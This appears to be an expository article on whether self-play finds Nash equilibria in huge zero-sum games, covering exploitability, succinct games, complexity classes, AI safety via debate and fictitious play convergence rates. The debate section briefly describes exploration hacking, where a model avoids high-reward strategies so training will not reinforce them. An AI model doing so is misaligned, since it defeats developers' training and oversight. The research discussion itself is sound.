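# Whether self-play learning reaches equilibrium in exponentially large zero-sum games

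## Zero-sum games, equilibrium and self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, two-player poker or rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theory's standard of good play for these games is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A common machine learning method for finding one is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, its past versions or a partner that trains with it. In small games, several learning rules provably approach equilibrium. It is less clear whether they do when each player has more strategies than any computer could list. In some games of that size, a program can quickly determine the result of a play, and in some of these, equilibrium play reveals the answer to a hard question, so it matters whether self-play reaches equilibrium.

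### Payoffs, mixed strategies and the value

The plainest description of a zero-sum game is a payoff matrix. Each row is a choice open to one player, each column is a choice open to the other, and each entry is what the row player wins, which is also what the column player loses. For rock-paper-scissors at a stake of 1 the matrix is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
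| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row or column is a pure strategy, a complete and deterministic plan of play. N is the number of pure strategies a player has, so here N is 3. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The row player draws a row from a mixed strategy x, and the column player draws a column from a mixed strategy y, each in private. The row player's expected payoff u(x, y) is the average of the matrix entries, each weighted by the probability that its row and column are drawn together.

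A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. For a fixed opponent strategy y, the payoff is linear in x, and a linear function over a set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a best response can therefore always be pure, even in games with no pure equilibrium. Matching pennies is the smallest such game. Two players each show one face of a coin, and the row player wins 1 if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. In each of the four possible outcomes, one player would rather have shown the other face, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is also the uniform mix, with an expected payoff of 0.

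Suppose now that one player must announce a strategy and the other may reply to it. In matching pennies with pure strategies, a row player who announces first loses 1 for certain, and a row player who hears the other's announcement wins 1 for certain. Announcing probabilities instead of a face removes the disadvantage: a row player who declares "heads half the time" expects to earn 0 whatever the reply. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), extends this to every finite payoff matrix:

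max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v

The value of the game is the number v such that the row player has a mixed strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the column player has one that concedes at most v on average.

The theorem makes equilibrium an unusually clear target in zero-sum games. Every equilibrium has the same payoff, v, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the players can prepare separately without coordinating. Neither property holds in general when the players' interests partly overlap. For example, when a couple choose between the opera and football and each would rather go together than alone, the game has three equilibria, each with a different pair of payoffs.

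Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of rows and columns of the payoff matrix. There is little need for learning if the matrix fits in a computer's memory, so learning rules are of interest for games whose matrix is too large to write down.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Learning rules usually approach an equilibrium without landing on it. An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains more than ε by deviating. A closely related measure, the duality gap, adds up what the two players could gain by switching to best responses:

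gap(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

The current payoff u(x, y) cancels out of this formula because it is subtracted in one player's gain and added in the other's. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. Papers on learning in games often report it as NashConv, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines for any number of players.

Exploitability is half the duality gap. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the expected return of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. Averaging over the seats cancels any advantage of moving first.

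If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 1/4 per round. Always playing rock would earn 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and always playing scissors 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, so paper is the best response. When this rock-heavy player faces a copy of itself, as in self-play, the two break even, but each could gain 1/4 by switching to paper, so the duality gap is 1/2 and the exploitability is 1/4. For a player who always chooses rock, the gap is 2 and the exploitability is 1, the worst possible. Both players score 0 against their own copies, as they would at equilibrium, so a self-play score doesn't measure progress.

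Strictly, these numbers describe a pair of strategies. If the rock-heavy player instead faces an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, only the opponent can gain by changing strategy, and the gap falls to 1/4. Exploitability for a single player is calculated as if both sides used that player's strategy.

The row player's best reply to any y earns at least v, so if the gap of (x, y) is g, x earns at least v − g against every opponent, including opponents who never appeared in training. A pair with gap ε is an ε-equilibrium, and an ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε, hence an exploitability of at most ε. Murphy warns that in general games the payoffs of an ε-equilibrium can be very different from those of an exact equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the payoff of an ε-equilibrium always lies within ε of v.

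Strategies with low exploitability may still look nothing like an equilibrium. If the stake in rock-paper-scissors is cut from 1 to 0.01, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of only 0.01. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn something from the equilibrium strategy, though not for someone who only wants to avoid losing much.

Rudolph and colleagues also give a practical reason for using exploitability, which is that in complex games, strategies with low but nonzero exploitability tend to beat actual opponents reliably. However, measuring exploitability can take a lot of computation, because every evaluation requires a best response, which can itself be hard to find.

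### Game trees and the number of strategies

Most games unfold over several moves, and a game tree describes them more naturally than a matrix does. Each node is a history of play, each branch is a move, and each endpoint gives the payoffs. Chance events, such as dice rolls and card shuffles, have their own nodes. An information set is a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move, so the player must act the same way at all of them.

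Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, illustrates this with Kuhn poker, which is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player stakes one chip and receives one card. The first player checks or bets another chip. After a check, the second player can also check, and the players then compare cards. If the second player bets instead, the first player must fold or call. After an opening bet, the second player must fold or call. Each player knows the betting and only their own card, so the first player has three information sets at the start, one per card, and three more after a check and a bet. The second player has three after a check and three after a bet.

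A pure strategy fixes a move at every one of a player's information sets, including those that play may never reach. A player with d decision points and A actions at each therefore has A^d pure strategies (Kroer 2022, *Lecture Note 6*). In Kuhn poker, each player has six decision points with two actions at each, which gives 2^6 = 64 pure strategies and a 64 by 64 payoff matrix. Garrido-Merchán solves the game and finds a value of −1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player. With a hundred two-way decisions instead of six, each player would have 2^100 pure strategies, about 1.3 × 10^30.

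A player can avoid this exponential growth in the number of plans by using a behavioural strategy, which assigns a separate probability distribution to each information set in the tree instead of mixing over complete plans. If players never forget what they knew or did earlier (perfect recall), behavioural strategies can achieve everything that mixed strategies can. Kuhn poker then needs six probabilities instead of a distribution over 64 plans, and the game with a hundred decisions needs a hundred probabilities.

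No such simplification is available when a single move has an enormous number of options. A player who sends one 100-bit message has only one decision point, but every possible string is a separate action, so the player has 2^100 pure strategies and the tree has 2^100 branches at that node. A machine that checked a billion messages a second would need about forty trillion years to go through them. If the opponent reads the message and answers yes or no, each message creates a separate information set, and the opponent has 2^(2^100) pure strategies. The rules may still fit on a page if a short program can compute the payoff of any one play. Such a game is called succinct, and its N is typically exponential in the length of the description.

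A game can be very large without hiding any information. A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node, as in chess and Go, where both players always see the whole position. Backward induction solves such games. It starts from a node whose branches all lead to endpoints, picks the best endpoint for the player who moves there, replaces the node with that endpoint's payoff, and repeats until it reaches the root. At a chance node, it takes the average payoff instead. The result is an equilibrium in pure strategies, and the work grows only linearly with the size of the tree. Chess and Go therefore have optimal deterministic strategies, but nobody can compute them this way because the trees are too large. Kroer cites estimates of about 10^45 nodes for chess and 10^172 for Go.

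Backward induction can fail when information is hidden. Matching pennies becomes a tree if the row player moves first and the column player moves second without seeing the row player's coin. The column player's two nodes then form one information set, so the player must act the same way at both. Because heads is best at one node and tails at the other, there is no single best move to pass back up the tree. Simultaneous moves are equivalent to a hidden first move, so researchers class simultaneous games as games of imperfect information. Some of these games have pure equilibria, but in general they require mixed strategies, because a predictable player reveals what the rules would have kept hidden.

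### Learning, and what it means to reach equilibrium

The definition of equilibrium specifies which pairs of strategies qualify, but not how players would find them. A learning dynamic is a rule that determines each player's next strategy from the play so far. One simple rule is to play a best response to the opponent's last move. More careful rules aim to keep regret low, where regret is how much more the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned than the player did.

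Self-play applies a learning rule to both sides at once, so each learner faces an opponent that changes with every update rather than a fixed one. If both players in matching pennies play the best response to each other's last move, they cycle through all four outcomes indefinitely. Rudolph and colleagues warn that naive self-play in games with imperfect information can produce maximally exploitable strategies. Developers commonly train a learner against past versions of itself as well as the latest one, partly to avoid overfitting to a single opponent.

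A claim that self-play "reaches equilibrium" may refer to the average strategy, which is the mixture of all strategies played during learning, or to the last iterate, which is the strategy held at the final step. The two can differ greatly. In a small experiment by Garrido-Merchán, two players of matching pennies follow fictitious play, in which each best-responds to the other's record of past moves. After 20,000 rounds, both have played heads with a frequency of 0.5025. An opponent who knew that frequency could earn only 0.005 per round, so the average strategies are nearly in equilibrium. But each player's current strategy is always a pure choice of heads or tails, with an exploitability of 1 throughout the run.

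Convergence of the average is useful because the average is itself a playable strategy. In a game with many moves, the player picks one past version at random before the game begins and follows it to the end. Doing this directly requires storing every past version. A developer who keeps only the final checkpoint needs the last iterate to converge, which a theorem about averages does not guarantee.

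A claim about equilibrium may also concern the neural network that a developer deploys. In large games a network computes the strategy because no table could hold it, but the classical convergence theorems apply to exact strategies, not approximations. Neural fictitious self-play, for instance, replaces the record of past moves with a second network that learns to imitate the agent's own past play. Even if a theorem guarantees that the true average converges, the deployed player's quality depends on how accurately this network imitates it. A network may also prove hard to exploit although no theorem covers the way it was trained. Exploitability therefore has to be measured on the network itself, as Rudolph and colleagues did with exact calculations in five games that have millions of information sets. Those calculations traverse the game tree, which is not possible when one move is a choice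 among 2^100 messages.

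## How equilibrium play in a judged game answers hard questions

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Computer scientists compare the two by counting steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can decide, and the class NP contains those where every yes answer has a proof that such an algorithm can check. A standard NP question, called satisfiability, is whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, and no known polynomial-time method always finds one that works when one exists, but a computer can check any assignment almost instantly.

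When two players want opposite verdicts, the judge can use an even simpler check. In the formula (a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b), each bracket is a clause, and all the clauses must be true at once. One player wants the formula to be satisfiable and chooses an assignment. The other chooses a clause without seeing the assignment. The judge, a short program, checks only that clause and gives the first player 1 point if the assignment makes it true and 0 otherwise. The last column below is a fourth clause that is not yet part of the formula.

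| | a or b | a or not b | not a or b | not a or not b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a true, b true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a true, b false | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a false, b true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a false, b false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three clauses, setting both variables to true satisfies every clause, so the first player always wins and the value of the game is 1. Adding the fourth clause makes the formula unsatisfiable, because every assignment now fails exactly one clause. Both players then do best by choosing uniformly at random, and the value falls to 3/4. A formula is satisfiable exactly when the first player has an assignment that always wins, so the equilibrium payoff is 1 only for satisfiable formulas, even though the judge never checks more than one clause per game.

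However, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. If an unsatisfiable formula has m clauses, the second player can win with probability at least 1/m by picking a clause at random, but may be unable to guarantee more. With a million clauses, the first player's equilibrium payoff could be 0.999999, compared with 1 for a satisfiable formula. If the judge instead checks the whole formula, the payoff is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not, and the second player's move makes no difference.

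### Succinct games and the class S2P

In a succinct game, the judge is a Boolean circuit C, a network of logic gates that takes the two players' strategies i and j as input and outputs the payoff C(i, j). A circuit with a few thousand gates can define a payoff matrix with 2^100 rows and columns. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, call such games circuit games and note that they cover essentially any game description from which payoffs are easy to compute.

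The simplest succinct games to interpret are those where one side has a move that wins against every reply. They define a class of questions called S2P, short for symmetric polynomial time, which Canetti introduced independently of Russell and Sundaram. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025), in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, describe it as a contest between two all-powerful provers, one arguing for yes and the other for no. For a question x, the yes-prover sends a message y, the no-prover sends a message z, and a polynomial-time judge R returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. A family of questions belongs to S2P if some judge R meets two conditions for every x in the family:

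- If the answer is yes, there is a y such that R(x, y, z) = 1 for every z.
- If the answer is no, there is a z such that R(x, y, z) = 0 for every y.

The payoff matrix therefore has either a row of 1s or a column of 0s, and the value is 1 or 0 accordingly.

Satisfiability fits this definition if the judge reads the whole formula. A harder question, in which the second player matters more, is whether the formula's last satisfying assignment ends in 1. Assignments here are strings of 1s (true) and 0s (false), sorted in increasing order. A single satisfying assignment that ends in 1 doesn't prove that the last one does, because a later one may end in 0. In the game, each player submits an assignment. The judge discards any that fails to satisfy the formula, keeps the later of those that remain, and answers yes if it ends in 1. For the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b), the satisfying assignments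 are 01 and 10. A yes-prover who submits 01 loses to a no-prover who submits 10, and no submission can beat 10. The player on the correct side wins by submitting the last satisfying assignment. If there is none, the judge discards everything and answers no.

This question belongs to P^NP, the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with access to a solver for NP problems. Gajulapalli and colleagues note that S2P contains all of P^NP. S2P lies inside ZPP^NP, where the algorithm may also use random numbers and may occasionally fail to answer, but never answers wrongly.

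### Exact and approximate values

Most succinct games have neither a row of 1s nor a column of 0s, so their value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) shows that computing this value exactly is EXP-complete. EXP is the class of questions that an algorithm can decide in exponential time, and an EXP-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class. EXP provably contains questions that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can decide, so no such algorithm can compute the exact value of every succinct game.

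Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, prove the hardness by building a computation into the payoffs. They take a circuit of AND and OR gates with known inputs and m wires. One player has two strategies for each wire, claiming that it carries 1 or claiming that it carries 0. Some of the opponent's strategies penalise particular kinds of error, such as a claim that an AND gate outputs 1 when one of its inputs is 0. Another penalises the claim that the circuit outputs 0, and the rest force the first player to put probability 1/m on each wire. The first player can avoid a loss exactly when the circuit outputs 1. A succinct game can encode a circuit with exponentially many wires, enough to represent any exponential-time computation.

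In this construction, if the circuit outputs 0, a player who describes every wire truthfully loses at most 1/m. When m is exponentially large, the game's values for outputs 0 and 1 differ by an exponentially small amount.

An approximate value is easier to compute. Fortnow and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a game's value is at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k, given a promise that one of the two is true. They prove that this problem is complete for promise-S2P, the version of S2P for questions that come with such a promise. They show that it is at least as hard as any S2P question by using the games above, which have value 1 or 0 and so satisfy the promise with u = 1/2 and k = 3.

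The proof that it is no harder has to convert a game that may require mixing into one where a single move wins. It uses a sampling theorem by Newman, Althöfer, and Lipton and Young. In a game with payoffs of 0 and 1, each player can come within ε of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of about ln N / (2ε²) pure strategies. If N is 2^100 and ε is 0.1, the list has about 3,500 entries. In the converted game, each player submits a whole list, and the judge averages the payoff over all pairings and compares the average with u. The player on the correct side has a list that wins against every list the opponent could submit.

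Near-optimal strategies can therefore be short, although the theorem gives no quick way to find them. Fortnow and colleagues find them with an algorithm that uses an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any NP question in one step.

Exactly optimal strategies may have no manageable description. *Patience of Matrix Games* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2012) constructs games with payoffs of 0 and 1 that are quick to compute, where a player's only optimal strategy uses some move with probability roughly N^(−N/2). For N = 2^100, writing out that probability would take more than 10^31 binary digits. Any practical guarantee therefore has to cover near-equilibria as well as exact ones.

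### Debate and PSPACE

Players can settle harder questions if they take turns responding to each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through self-play in such a game. Two agents receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides who wins. The proposal is meant for human judges, but in their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power.

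The range of questions the judge can settle grows with the number of statements. With none, the judge answers alone and can decide questions in P. With one, a debater can supply a proof for the judge to check, which extends the range to NP. With two, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that survives every reply y?" The second debater sees x before choosing y, whereas the players in an S2P game choose independently. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate decides every question in PSPACE, the class of questions an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, traces the underlying result to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981).

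Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many primes there are below 2^100. One debater, Alice, states the total and the number in the lower half, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a wrong half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests it. The judge has done some subtraction and one primality test, whereas counting directly with the best method they cite would take about 2^50 steps. If Alice's total is right and she keeps telling the truth, Bob cannot win.

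The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have one debater write out the value of every gate in a circuit, while the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the pointer, the disputed value and the gate's two inputs, which total about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. The researchers apply the same method to the judge's own computation to prove that a judge can settle any PSPACE question after reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

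Although these debates are short, Feigenbaum points out that a pure strategy in such a game takes exponential space to write down. In the prime-counting game, Bob can make 2^100 different sequences of choices, and Alice needs an answer to each. Her strategy can be described briefly as "always state the true count", but following it requires being able to count the primes.

### Tolerance

These results assume optimal play, which learning rules usually only approach. The tolerance of a game is the largest distance from equilibrium at which the play still determines the right answer. One way to get the answer from the play is to take it as yes if the average payoff is above 1/2. The payoff of an ε-equilibrium lies within ε of the value, so when the value must be either 0 or 1, any ε below 1/2 gives the right answer. The equivalent limit on exploitability is 1/4, because exploitability is half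 the duality gap and one player's possible gain may account for the whole gap.

There is less room for error when the judge uses randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats each question as a separate zero-sum game where the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge says yes. The game's value is at least c when the correct answer is yes and at most s when it is no. If the threshold for answering yes is halfway between c and s, the error ε must be below (c − s)/2. For one of the paper's protocols, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5, so the limit is 1/10. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s.

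When the answer depends on the exact value, the tolerance ε can be exponentially small. Suppose one player writes down a 100-bit number and the other wins 1 by guessing it. The value to the guesser is 2^−100. If we change the judge's program so that the guesser always loses, the value is 0. Fortnow and colleagues use this kind of gap to encode questions of the form "does every y have a matching z?" Telling the two games apart by their payoffs requires an ε of about 2^−101. The sampling theorem doesn't help at this precision, because the list it requires would be longer than the list of all pure strategies.

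Irving and colleagues intend a trained debater's answer to be usable without running the debate, so the answer is the debater's opening claim rather than the payoff. Suppose Alice states a wrong prime count with probability p. A perfect opponent would win all of those debates, but Alice could guarantee a win by telling the truth, so the duality gap is at least p. If the exploitability, which is half the duality gap, is 0.05, she could be wrong up to 10% of the time.

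### The five premises

Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the equilibrium of debate and that self-play would find it. For a trained system to inherit the guarantee, five things have to be true:

1. Every near-equilibrium of the game gives the right answer.
2. Strategies that good exist among those the players can compute.
3. Training finds them.
4. The exploitability that remains is below the tolerance.
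5. The deployed strategy is the one that the theorem covers.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make a closely related argument for the safety of an AI research agent. Their argument requires a developer to show that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, that such equilibria produce few errors, that the error rate stays low during deployment, and that the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. They don't think a strong case of this kind is possible yet.

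Whether near-equilibria give the right answer depends only on the rules and the judge. Every near-equilibrium has to give the right answer, because developers can't choose which one training will reach. For the formal judges above, this follows from the proofs. With a human judge, it depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they regard as an empirical question.

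The second premise is needed because the players in the theorems have unlimited computing power. Even if every question has a winning message or a short list of good strategies, there may be no feasible program that can produce them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address part of this problem with debates that an honest player can win in polynomial time.

Even if a network could represent a good strategy, training might never find it. It could cycle through strategies without settling, or stop at a point where no small change helps but a larger one might. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

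The fourth premise compares a measured quantity with a property of the game, and the comparison has to hold for each question. Exploitability can average 0.01 across many questions even if it is 0.25 on one question in 25, and 0.25 is already the limit for a game with value 0 or 1.

The last premise fails if the theorem covers the average strategy but the developer deploys the last iterate or an imperfect imitation of the average. The questions may also change after training, and the network may then play differently. To address this, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training throughout deployment.

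## Fictitious play and how slowly it can converge

Whether training finds a near-equilibrium is easiest to study with exact best responses and no neural networks. The oldest learning rule of this kind is fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed at the RAND Corporation in 1949 and published in 1951. Two players repeat the same game, and in each round each player chooses a pure best response to the mixed strategy given by the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Each player's own frequencies form an average strategy, and the pair of average strategies is the candidate equilibrium.

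Fictitious play is an idealised form of training against past versions of an opponent. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, note that DeepMind used a descendant of it to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Fictitious play has no step size to tune. A player only has to keep one score per pure strategy, which is what that strategy would have earned against all the opponent's moves so far, and choose the strategy with the highest score. In the modern version both players update at the same time, but Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that the players take turns in Brown's version.

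### The first rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they make the same move in every round, and one set of scores describes both.

| Round | Both play | Rock's score afterwards | Paper's score | Scissors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
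| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 10 | Rock | 2 | −3 | 1 |

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the full pattern. The runs have lengths 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. After 9k² rounds, the players have chosen rock 3k² − 2k times, paper 3k² times and scissors 3k² + 2k times. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, so the frequencies are close to one third, but the players then choose rock for the next 61 rounds.

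The duality gap of the average strategies is twice the highest score divided by the number of rounds, because each player could have earned that score with one fixed move. After 9k² rounds the highest score is 2k, so the gap is 4/(9k). The gap falls as t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds, from 0.44 after 9 rounds to 0.044 after 900 and 0.0044 after 90,000.

This rate comes from the lengthening runs. A move ties with itself, so repeating it leaves its own score unchanged, and the highest score can rise only around a switch to another move. Each switch takes longer than the last because the next move's score starts further below the highest score. Reaching a highest score of h therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to h².

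### Robinson's theorem

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the duality gap goes to zero in every finite zero-sum game, for both the simultaneous and the alternating version of fictitious play. The proof is by induction on the size of the payoff matrix. With one row and one column, the gap is zero. For a larger matrix, Robinson divides play into blocks of b rounds and tracks the total gap, which is the duality gap times the number of rounds played.

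In some blocks of b rounds, every row and every column is a best response at some point. Since a score changes by at most a per round, where a is the largest absolute payoff, every score must then be close to the leading one at the end of the block. The total gap is at most 4ab, however long the players had been playing before.

In the other blocks, some row or column is never a best response, so deleting it would not change any move. The players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds. If b is large enough, the total gap therefore grows by less than εb/2 during such a block. Adding up the blocks gives a total gap below 4ab + εt/2, which is less than εt once t reaches 8ab/ε.

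The induction also implies a rate. Each added row or column multiplies the number of rounds by a factor of order 1/ε, and a matrix with m rows and n columns is m + n − 2 steps away from a single entry. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes at most about (1/ε)^(m+n−2) rounds, so the gap falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For rock-paper-scissors this guarantees only t^(−1/4). *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) adds that the bound omits a constant factor of a·2^(m+n). If both players have 2^100 strategies, the bound allows the number of rounds to grow by a factor of 2^(2^101 − 2) every time the gap halves, so it is no use in practice.

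The theorem also requires both players to follow the rule. *Approximating the Solution*, a section of UCLA lecture notes, describes a game where the row player wins √2 if both choose their first option, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The game's value is about 0.59, but a column player who knows that the opponent uses fictitious play can predict every move and lose nothing after the first round. The notes instead recommend the method for approximately solving large matrix games. Each player's best score bounds the value from one side, so a user can stop at any time and know how accurate the estimate is. In a three-by-three example with value 0.5, the bounds after fifteen rounds are 0.385 and 0.5.

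When a game has many equilibria, the averages may approach the set of equilibria without converging to any one of them. Suppose the payoffs are 1, 0 and 1/4 in the first row and 0, 1 and 1/4 in the second. The column player's only optimal choice is the third column, while the row player can choose the first row with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in games of this kind the row player's frequencies never converge to a point under any tie-breaking rule, unless they start inside the equilibrium set. The gap still goes to zero, so the failure to converge to a point doesn't matter if every near-equilibrium gives the right answer.

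### Karlin's conjecture

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in all zero-sum games, whatever their size. Simulation results were consistent with the conjecture for decades.

The first counterexample depends on how ties are broken. Each player names a number from 1 to n, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers match, so the payoff matrix is the identity matrix. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, proved that the gap in this game can fall as slowly as t^(−1/n) if an adversary breaks every tie to slow convergence. They nest small games inside larger ones. With three numbers, the row player first names 3 so often that the column player avoids it. Both players then use only 1 and 2, repeating a slow run of the two-number game until the row player has named all three numbers equally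 often, and the cycle starts again.

Real players would be unlikely to break ties like this, so Daskalakis and Pan distinguished the strong conjecture they had refuted, which allows arbitrary tie-breaking, from a weak one in which players break ties in a fixed order or at random. Their simulations with random tie-breaking were consistent with the weak conjecture.

Later proofs supported it for two classes of games. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed that if players break ties in a fixed order, the gap falls at least as fast as t^(−1/2) for every diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, including the identity matrix, and their bound does not depend on n. The reason is much the same as in rock-paper-scissors. Play alternates between two kinds of phase, the total gap rises by at most a constant over each pair of phases, and the number of rounds in each pair is at least the size of the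 total gap. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the same rate for generalised rock-paper-scissors, where n moves form a circle and each beats one neighbour and loses to the other. Their proof allows any tie-breaking rule, as long as both players start the same way and use the same rule.

Wang then refuted the weak conjecture with a game in which each player has ten strategies and the gap falls no faster than t^(−1/3). Nine of the strategies form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players stay in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and play in each copy undoes the progress they made in the others. Both players use the tenth strategy only in the first round, to set the starting scores, and no ties occur after that.

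### Arbitrarily slow games

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that convergence can be even slower than a cube-root rate. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k). The first move is prescribed, and every later best response is unique. They developed the games and proofs with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the construction in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

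The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors with slightly altered starting scores. Cycle q, which consists of one run of each move, lasts 9q + 18 rounds and raises the highest score by 1. By round t, a cycle takes on the order of √t rounds, so the highest score rises about once every √t rounds and the gap falls as t^(−1/2). For the gap to fall more slowly, the highest score has to rise more often, so the cycles have to be shorter.

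Seven extra moves achieve this by sending the players back to earlier cycles. Up to constant factors, stage q of the new game runs through cycles q to 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors, which takes about q² rounds and raises the highest score by q. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors would then continue with cycle 2q, but here the players switch to the extra moves for about another q² rounds. This restores the differences between the rock, paper and scissors scores to their values at the start of cycle q + 1, but with all three scores higher. The next stage then runs from cycle q + 1 to cycle 2q + 1. After q stages, the highest score is of order q² and the number of rounds t is of order q³, so the gap is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3).

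The payoffs are fixed during play, so they must make each extra move the best response at the right moment. One extra move marks the end of a stage. Its payoffs match those of a leading rock-paper-scissors move, with a correction for the number of cycles left that keeps its score just below the highest until the stage is over. The players then choose it once, which gives the first of six reset moves the highest score. Three of the reset moves lower the scores of the older moves so that they cannot interrupt the reset, and the other three raise those scores to their new positions.

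The enlarged game has the same kind of regular phases as rock-paper-scissors, so the step can start again from there. Going from k to k + 1 adds 2k + 3 moves, and one last move sets the starting scores. If we set all constants to 1, a gap of ε takes (1/ε)^k rounds:

| k | Strategies per player | Rounds for a gap of 0.5 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10^4 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 10^6 |
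| 4 | 20 | 16 | 10^8 |
| 6 | 44 | 64 | 10^12 |
| 8 | 76 | 256 | 10^16 |

The actual constants differ from game to game, so only the growth is meaningful. At a billion rounds per second, 10^16 rounds would take almost four months, whereas linear programming solves a 76 by 76 matrix almost instantly. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on the accuracy required. When the value must be 0 or 1, any gap below 0.5 is enough to determine it, so slow convergence matters much less for small k.

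### Exponentially large games

The number of rounds doesn't measure the computation each best response takes. A player with 2^100 strategies can't keep a score for each one, so it has to search for the best reply to the opponent's past moves. In the satisfiability game where one player chooses an assignment and the other a clause, the first player has to find an assignment that satisfies as many of the past clauses as possible, which is at least as hard as satisfiability.

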